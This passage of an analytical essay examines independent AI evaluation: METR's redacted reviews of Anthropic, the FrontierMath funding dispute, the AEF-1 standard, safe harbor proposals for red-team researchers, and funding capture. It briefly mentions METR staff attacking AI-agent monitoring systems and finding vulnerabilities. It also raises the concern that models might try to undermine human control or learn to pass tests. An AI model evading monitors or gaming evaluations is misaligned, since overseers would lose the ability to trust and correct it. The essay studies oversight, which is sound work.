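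The criticism of the August report was more specific. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

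The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

METR's value of 1.97 came from non-public figures, so Anthropic could presumably have redacted it. Anthropic left it in, which is fairly good evidence that the company wasn't redacting everything embarrassing. This doesn't show that every other redaction was justified, and readers have to trust METR to complain if one wasn't.

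### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's main difficulty with a company involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. Epoch released it in November 2024, when the leading models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. OpenAI's role became widely known only in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it.

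OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of about 50 problems, which Epoch would keep to itself. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. The contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3.

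Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems therefore didn't know who was funding their work. Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some of them that an AI lab was providing funding, but hadn't done so systematically and hadn't named the lab. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six contributors hadn't known that OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. Besiroglu acknowledged that the lack of transparency was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

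The arrangement could have given OpenAI an advantage even if it kept its promise not to train on the problems. For example, a company that owns a test can try several versions of a model on it and release the one that does best. OpenAI's competitors couldn't do this with FrontierMath because they didn't have the problems.

The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated in December, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI had probably let its version use more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But OpenAI had run the December test itself, so readers had no independent result to compare it with at the time.

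Epoch promised that future contributors would know from the start who was paying and who would have access to their work. It now discloses that OpenAI owns the problems, and it made the same disclosure for Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI also funded. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used in scoring, along with their solutions, and Epoch holds out the other 20. In January 2026 Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had. If OpenAI had trained on its copies, the model would probably have done better on those 28. The numbers are small, and the held-out problems may be easier, but the result is still much better evidence than a verbal promise.

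Epoch also relies on donations and works with governments. It says on its *Support us* page that it doesn't lobby or advocate for any stance on AI policy. Much of its funding has come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Gyges links to investors in Anthropic. Epoch therefore has a financial connection on both sides when it compares Anthropic's models with OpenAI's. The connection with OpenAI is more worrying, because a foundation's grant doesn't normally give anyone ownership of the test.

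### What AEF-1 requires

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, evaluators need:

- open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals
- enough computing to explore and revise their tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
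- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results
- transparency about their methods

METR contributed to the standard, according to its *Careers* page, so it had some say in the rules for judging its own work, but it doesn't meet them easily. The table shows a rough application of the standard to three evaluations.

| Condition | METR on GPT-5, 2025 | METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | Epoch on the public o3, April 2025 |
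|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Met, before release | Met, well beyond the minimum | Met at the minimum level |
| Computing and time | Probably met | Probably met, with eleven weeks on site | Probably met |
| Scope and methods | Mostly met | Mostly met | Met, with problems that OpenAI had commissioned |
| Presentation of results | Not met, since OpenAI had to approve the report | Partly met, since METR could share its main conclusions but not most of the key evidence | Met |
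| Transparency about methods | Mostly met | Partly met | Mostly met, though most problems are secret |

Epoch's test of o3 ranks highest and required the least help from the company. The original launch of FrontierMath would rank lower on presentation because the contract barred Epoch from telling readers who owned the problems. OpenAI's own 25 percent score wouldn't qualify because it didn't come from an outside evaluation.

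Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. METR could meet every condition this year and have no access next year. It can keep testing public models as they are released, but it needs the company's agreement each time it wants internal data.

### Is the access worth it?

The best argument for cooperation is that it produces evidence nobody else can get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it would instead let evaluators see the information and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

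The November assessment supports this argument to some extent. Mowshowitz notes that the public models' scores alone are consistent with a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The increase is modest, but it matters for forecasting because a one-time jump is much less worrying than a lasting acceleration.

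METR has also found faults that no customer could have looked for. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI. These projects needed much less money and staff than a large benchmark, but they required the companies' consent.

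Gyges thinks this consent gives the companies too much power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. METR has only about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them.

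Gyges is right that METR isn't a regulator, and two and a half people can't supervise a company of that size. But the evidence so far doesn't suggest that Anthropic punishes criticism. METR published its unfavorable review of the February report in May, and by August its staff were working inside the company with more access than before. The social ties are harder to assess, because a friendly evaluator might soften a judgment without pressure from the company. Publishing the underlying evidence would help with this, so the redactions are a bigger problem.

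At least one METR employee seems uneasy about asking the public to rely on experts' private judgment. In September, writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for outsiders merely to "verify" or "audit" companies' claims. No settled method measures whether a model would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model has simply learned to do well on the tests. Accountants can certify accounts without publishing every receipt because accounting has established rules. AI evaluators have far fewer such rules to rely on, so other experts need to see their reasoning and data.

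METR's position has improved. Its earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described its work with companies as informal pilots and said it had no formal access commitments. METR now has an explicit right to disclose redactions, which makes them more embarrassing for the company and probably discourages the least justified ones. A contract guaranteeing access for a fixed period, whatever METR published, would address Gyges's objection about losing access. Anthropic could also let a second evaluator read the redacted evidence and publish its own conclusion. Anthropic already works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so this wouldn't require sharing secrets with competitors.

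## The 2024 proposal to let independent bodies choose researchers

METR is well enough known to negotiate with the companies it studies, but most evaluators have to fill in a form and wait. In March 2024, a group of 23 researchers, most of them at American universities, proposed that AI companies let outside bodies decide who gets research access and promise not to punish people who test models in good faith. Their paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024), also contains the fullest early criticism of the companies' own access programs. The researchers argued that the programs admitted too narrow a range of people, gave them too little money, and left the choice to companies that might prefer researchers who shared their values.

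### The complaints and the evidence for them

Longpre and colleagues report a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programs. Applicants without connections might never hear back or be rejected without being told why. The explanation may be innocent, since the companies had assigned few people to a large backlog of applications.

The evidence for these complaints comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They don't report how many people they talked to or how many shared each view. They call their sample imperfect because it leaves out people who decided against safety research, lacked access to the models, or feared legal trouble. Leaving these people out probably makes the deterrent effect look smaller than it was. On the other hand, researchers with a grievance were presumably more eager than others to join a paper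 demanding change.

The complaint that rejected applicants hear nothing back is easier to believe, because under its publication policy, OpenAI contacts only the applicants it selects. The complaint that selection favors well-connected researchers is weaker, because those researchers may also write better proposals. Without acceptance figures, outsiders can't tell whether connections or better proposals explain the selections.

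Longpre and colleagues also knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They do describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who had reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem." Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

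OpenAI, by contrast, was often lax about enforcing its rules, so researchers mostly worried about what it might do. Longpre and colleagues emailed the company to ask whether its usage policy made exceptions for research and got no reply. They think this uncertainty led researchers to wait and see what others had got away with, choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, and sometimes share their findings only with close contacts. If so, the main harm was that some studies were never done, which is plausible but very hard to document.

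### Seven companies' policies

The second source of evidence is a comparison of seven companies' published policies in early 2024. The table shows the parts that matter most to researchers with credits.

| Company | Access program for researchers | Promise not to take legal action | Appeal against enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Security research and academic safety research | Yes |
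| Meta | Yes, through downloadable weights | Security research, at Meta's discretion | No |
| Anthropic | Limited | Security research, at Anthropic's discretion | No |
| Cohere | Unclear | Partial, with stress testing allowed if researchers report harmful output | No |
| Google | No | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | Yes |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |

It is unclear whether Cohere had a program, because the paper's table includes one and its explanatory text doesn't. The comparison is otherwise more reliable than the discussions, since anyone could check the policies. But it covers only the companies' written policies. Midjourney, for example, had an appeals process and still suspended Southen repeatedly.

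### How delegated selection would work

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, is not to sue researchers who act in good faith, for instance under American laws against hacking and against breaking copy protection. The second, a technical safe harbor, is to make reasonable efforts not to penalize those researchers' accounts. Researchers need both because a company can end a study by closing an account, without suing anyone. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

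To carry out the second promise, a company has to distinguish researchers who ask for malicious code from criminals who do the same. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies delegate this job to trusted universities, nonprofits or government bodies. Each partner would review researchers' plans and give approved researchers access through its own API keys, the codes that identify an account. The company could trace all use of a key to the partner, which would be responsible for any misuse.

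Under the 2024 proposal, NAIRR, then two months old, would help assemble the network of partners, including international universities and nonprofits already in NAIRR, such as EleutherAI and MLCommons. Companies could keep some control over access.

A company that refused to delegate the choice of researchers could still publish its selection criteria, answer every applicant by a deadline, and give reasons for its decisions. Longpre and colleagues sketch how appeals might work under such an arrangement. A medical group would register its study in advance, listing its members, API key, timetable and any topics that break the usage policy, such as questions about poisons. If those questions triggered an alarm, the company would check the registration before acting.

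The company could suspend an unregistered account immediately. Before suspending a registered one, it would check whether the group belonged to a recognized institution, whether the forbidden questions matched the plan, and whether the group had followed the disclosure rules. If the company still suspended the account, it would have to explain why. The group could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

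This would be a big improvement on OpenAI's grants, where a researcher can describe a risky test in the application but has no assurance that the company will tolerate it. However, the company would learn in advance what researchers plan to test, and could fix a few embarrassing examples without fixing the underlying fault. Evaluators could reduce this risk by registering the topics but not the exact questions.

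### Michigan and Meta's data

Longpre and colleagues cite as a precedent the University of Michigan, which acts as the trusted intermediary for independent access to Meta's data on social media users. This shows that a large technology company will sometimes let a university handle access to something sensitive. It is less informative about policing misuse, because the main danger with stored data is a leak, whereas a language model can produce new harmful material on request.

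An intermediary also has no control over what the company keeps available. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reports that Meta cut back access to its data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, opened a new library of content for researchers in 2023, and closed its older CrowdTangle tool in August 2024. Even if Michigan chose researchers fairly, it could not offer them a tool that Meta had shut down. NAIRR's reviewers likewise have no control over whether companies keep donated credits available.

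Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a national regulator can make a reasoned request for data from the largest online platforms, including social media platforms, on behalf of "vetted researchers." Because the request goes through the regulator, the platform can't choose an intermediary that favors it. The researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure.

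Putting this into practice has been harder. Burnat and Davidson audited 19 designated services using documents up to the end of 2024 and found few formal arrangements for vetted researchers. Their two coders agreed on 78 percent of ratings (kappa 0.71), much better than Lavinda's two passes did on most questions. X, formerly Twitter, had closed its academic program in 2023 and was sending researchers to paid plans costing up to $5,000 a month. AI companies could respond to a similar law in the same way unless a regulator enforced it.

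### Problems with the proposal

Longpre and colleagues recognize that a company might pick only a few partners or leave out its critics. Having NAIRR help choose the partners would make this harder, but NAIRR depends on the same companies to donate model access. A company could also accept every partner but offer them very little.

Making partners responsible for misuse is a more serious problem, because it gives them a reason to reject the riskiest studies. Suppose a university approves 100 researchers, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of causing an incident that the company blames on the university. The chance of at least one incident is:

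1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent

Longpre and colleagues don't specify what being responsible for the researchers would involve. If one incident could end access for all 100 researchers, a sensible administrator would reject red-teamers and approve people doing less risky work, such as studying grammar. The university might then be stricter than the company. Connecticut's consortium already forbids recipients to create harmful content. Giving each researcher a separate key would help, because the company could suspend one person without cutting off the rest.

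The proposal also favors people with institutional backing. The first check in the appeals process is affiliation with a recognized academic or research body, which an independent artist like Southen might fail. The suggested institutions aren't limited to rich universities, since they include Masakhane, the community behind several of the African language benchmarks. But people without an affiliation would still need a partner institution to vouch for them, and it has little reason to do so if it takes the blame for what they do.

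Delegation wouldn't pay for more tests either. A university might distribute OpenAI's $1,000 grants more fairly, but each grant would still be $1,000. Delegation may also add another wait, as Lavinda found.

### The companies' reasons for choosing

Companies have good reasons to screen researchers. Applicants have an incentive to lie to get free access to an expensive model, and someone who wants help with a crime could present the request as a safety study. Companies also want to protect their intellectual property and sensitive data. Checking research plans takes staff time.

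Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor wouldn't shield criminals, because it protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. This argument works for the promise not to sue but is weaker for the promise not to suspend accounts, since a criminal who already has working attack code from a model won't care about failing a later review. Their plan for advance registration partly addresses this problem.

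The case for screening researchers has also become stronger since the proposal was published in 2024, when OpenAI's leading model was GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into AISI's hardest test network, so giving the wrong person a version with weak safeguards could do much more damage. That is a reason for somebody careful to do the screening, but not for the company whose product is under test to also judge whether the research question is worth asking.

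### Whittaker on dependence

Delegated selection would stop a company from turning down an awkward proposal, but it wouldn't help if researchers had already decided not to write one. Meredith Whittaker, now president of the Signal Foundation, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). She argued that because modern AI depends on data and computing that a few companies control, those companies can influence what universities study and what the public learns about AI. Adan and colleagues draw on her argument in their account of independence. They take it to mean that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure are under pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even if nobody censors them.

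Whittaker compares this with the Cold War, when the US military dominated research funding, which shaped what academics studied and helped punish dissenters. Whittaker thinks companies support their weakest critics. In a passage that Casilli, a professor at Télécom Paris, shared on a mailing list, Whittaker objects to "AI bias bounties," which pay people for finding discriminatory behavior in a model. Whittaker argues that these bounties treat discrimination as a fault in the code and put engineers in charge of defining it, while leaving out scholars who question the companies' power.

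This objection applies to much of the research that credits support. A benchmark can show that a chatbot gives worse medical answers in Hausa than in English, but not whether a hospital should depend on the chatbot's maker at all. Even so, the hospital's patients are better off if somebody measures the errors. The objection would be more serious if grants for benchmarks drew people away from broader criticism. That could happen, but free API credits seem a weak incentive for a scholar of political economy.

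In a later series of social media posts, Whittaker wrote that academics could either pay retail prices for access or get a discount by tying themselves to a big technology company. No academic could afford the retail price, Whittaker wrote, giving the example of a $100 billion training run. Testing costs far less than training, and a foundation could easily pay the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 bill. Evaluators can therefore avoid depending on big technology companies more easily than people who want to build a leading model.

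Whittaker also questioned whether governments should divert money from schools and libraries to Google, Amazon and Microsoft on behalf of researchers. Connecticut's program, which pays Google for its credits, is open to this criticism. Publicly owned machines such as Isambard-AI are less open to it, although the government still had to buy the chips from Nvidia. Public funding still changes whom a researcher has to please, even when the money goes to a technology company.

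### Evidence from other industries

Some of the best evidence that funding affects research comes from medicine, tobacco and food. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reviews this evidence and reports that studies funded by makers of drugs and medical devices routinely find the funders' products more effective than other studies do. Tobacco-funded scientists were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Reviews by researchers with soda-industry money were much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity.

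Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection," in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. For example, 100 groups might want to test a chatbot, half of them using methods that tend to expose serious faults. If the company gives credits to ten groups from that half and 30 from the other, about a quarter of the funded papers will find serious faults, even if everyone reports honestly. The share would have been about half if the company had chosen at random. If surveyed, the 40 grantees would report no pressure from the company.

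A company can also influence which explanations get attention. Coca-Cola funded research on inactivity, which is a real cause of obesity but doesn't involve the company's product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see something similar in social media, where companies supported studies of how users could behave better instead of how the platforms should change. The equivalent in AI might be supporting studies of how people misuse a model more generously than studies of faults in the model itself. OpenAI's list of research areas covers both, so it alone isn't evidence of such a bias.

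Small decisions about methods matter too. Meta's researchers used a lenient test of statistical significance, p < 0.1, in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being. Studies of its effects on the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used stricter corrections. One found that votes for Trump fell by 2.6 percent among people who left the platform. Before correction, p was 0.015, which would normally count as significant. After correction it was 0.076, so the researchers treated the result as not significant, although it would have passed the test used in the well-being study.

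Bak-Coleman and colleagues find this suspicious, but the correction was good practice, because researchers who test many outcomes will find some differences by chance. The lenient standard in the well-being study is harder to defend. Evaluators of AI models make similar choices when they decide how many attempts an agent gets or how much compute it can use, and an evaluator hoping for another grant could favor the flattering option without noticing.

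These comparisons make it likely that company support affects some AI research, but they don't show by how much. A drug company may pay for a whole trial, including salaries, while $1,000 in credits pays for little beyond tokens. None of the studies that Bak-Coleman and colleagues use as examples isolates the effect of API credits.

### Evidence from AI research

Researchers have published many unwelcome results with company support, including the scores on the African language benchmarks and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports.

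Sayash Kapoor, the second author of the 2024 paper that accused companies of favoritism, went on to lead the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which received API credits from OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI evidently doesn't refuse everyone who publicly criticizes its programs. But Kapoor was a well-known researcher at Princeton, and refusing him would have looked bad. A doctoral student at a less famous university might feel less safe criticizing the company.

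These examples show that credits don't always silence researchers, but credits could still moderately affect what researchers choose to study. The secrecy about FrontierMath isn't evidence about credits, because OpenAI had commissioned that benchmark.

The suspensions that Longpre and colleagues describe aren't clear cases of a company withdrawing credits to punish a critic either, because the paper doesn't report whether any of the suspended researchers held credits, and Southen was paying for access. Southen's case does show that critics can lose access even when they pay for it.

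Social media offers closer parallels. Longpre and colleagues cite Facebook's decision in 2021 to disable the Ad Observatory, a New York University project that studied advertising on the platform. They also cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. Burnat and Davidson report that X's price increases in 2023 ended many research projects, including Botometer, a tool for spotting automated accounts. Those projects lost access because of the price, whatever their findings. Researchers with API credits face the same risk when a grant runs out.

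A lottery could measure part of the effect of credits on researchers' work. OpenAI could collect 200 competent proposals, draw 100 winners, and later have reviewers who didn't know who had won compare the two groups' papers. The reviewers could check whether the winners tested more of OpenAI's models, dropped more of the awkward questions in their original plans, or described similar results more gently. Some losers would lack the money to finish, so the comparison would work best if a foundation gave the losers equivalent cash. It still wouldn't detect whether researchers had softened their proposals before applying, since those who did would be in both groups.

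### What companies have promised since

In late January 2024, before the safe harbor paper was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its promise not to take legal action to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research." Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any of the seven companies had come to a full legal safe harbor, though they found its scope ambiguous. The word "academic" could exclude an independent nonprofit. The change also protected researchers only from lawsuits, not from suspension, which OpenAI's grantees have more reason to fear.

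More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that reward people for finding security flaws, announced a standard safe harbor for AI research that any company can choose to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorized research and to support researchers if someone else does. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to a reporter's request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

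Both companies had kept tighter control over outside security research. OpenAI chose the members of its red-teaming network and assigned their work, which could be as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy allowed researchers to do only what was "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability existed. That rule is sensible for someone who has found a way into a company's servers but unsuitable for measuring how often a model misbehaves, which takes many attempts.

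The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed commitments. Companies that follow it agree to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This includes access to the models' written reasoning, if available, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI's ordinary credits don't include access to those versions.

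The Code also includes much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Companies must publish their criteria for judging applications and may not train their models on evaluators' tests without permission. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as privacy and disclosure. A company can delay publication by at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. OpenAI's publication policy has no such limit.

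These commitments concern systemic risks from the most advanced models, so a team studying errors in Ewe mathematics problems may not qualify. A company does not have to give access if it judges its model to be as safe as another that meets the Code's conditions. Nobody has defined how many evaluators or how much free use would be "adequate."

The Code is also voluntary, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), although companies that don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission gave signatories time to put everything in place, and its enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

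Above all, the Code lets companies choose the evaluators. Published criteria make it easier to challenge an unfair rejection, but the company still decides who meets them. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, its response to the Code, the nonprofit Partnership on AI asked for later versions to include more detailed guidance on outside evaluation and "robust safe harbor provisions for evaluators." A later version could also let the EU's AI Office, or universities it trusts, choose some of the evaluators, much as national regulators can already request platform data on behalf of vetted researchers.
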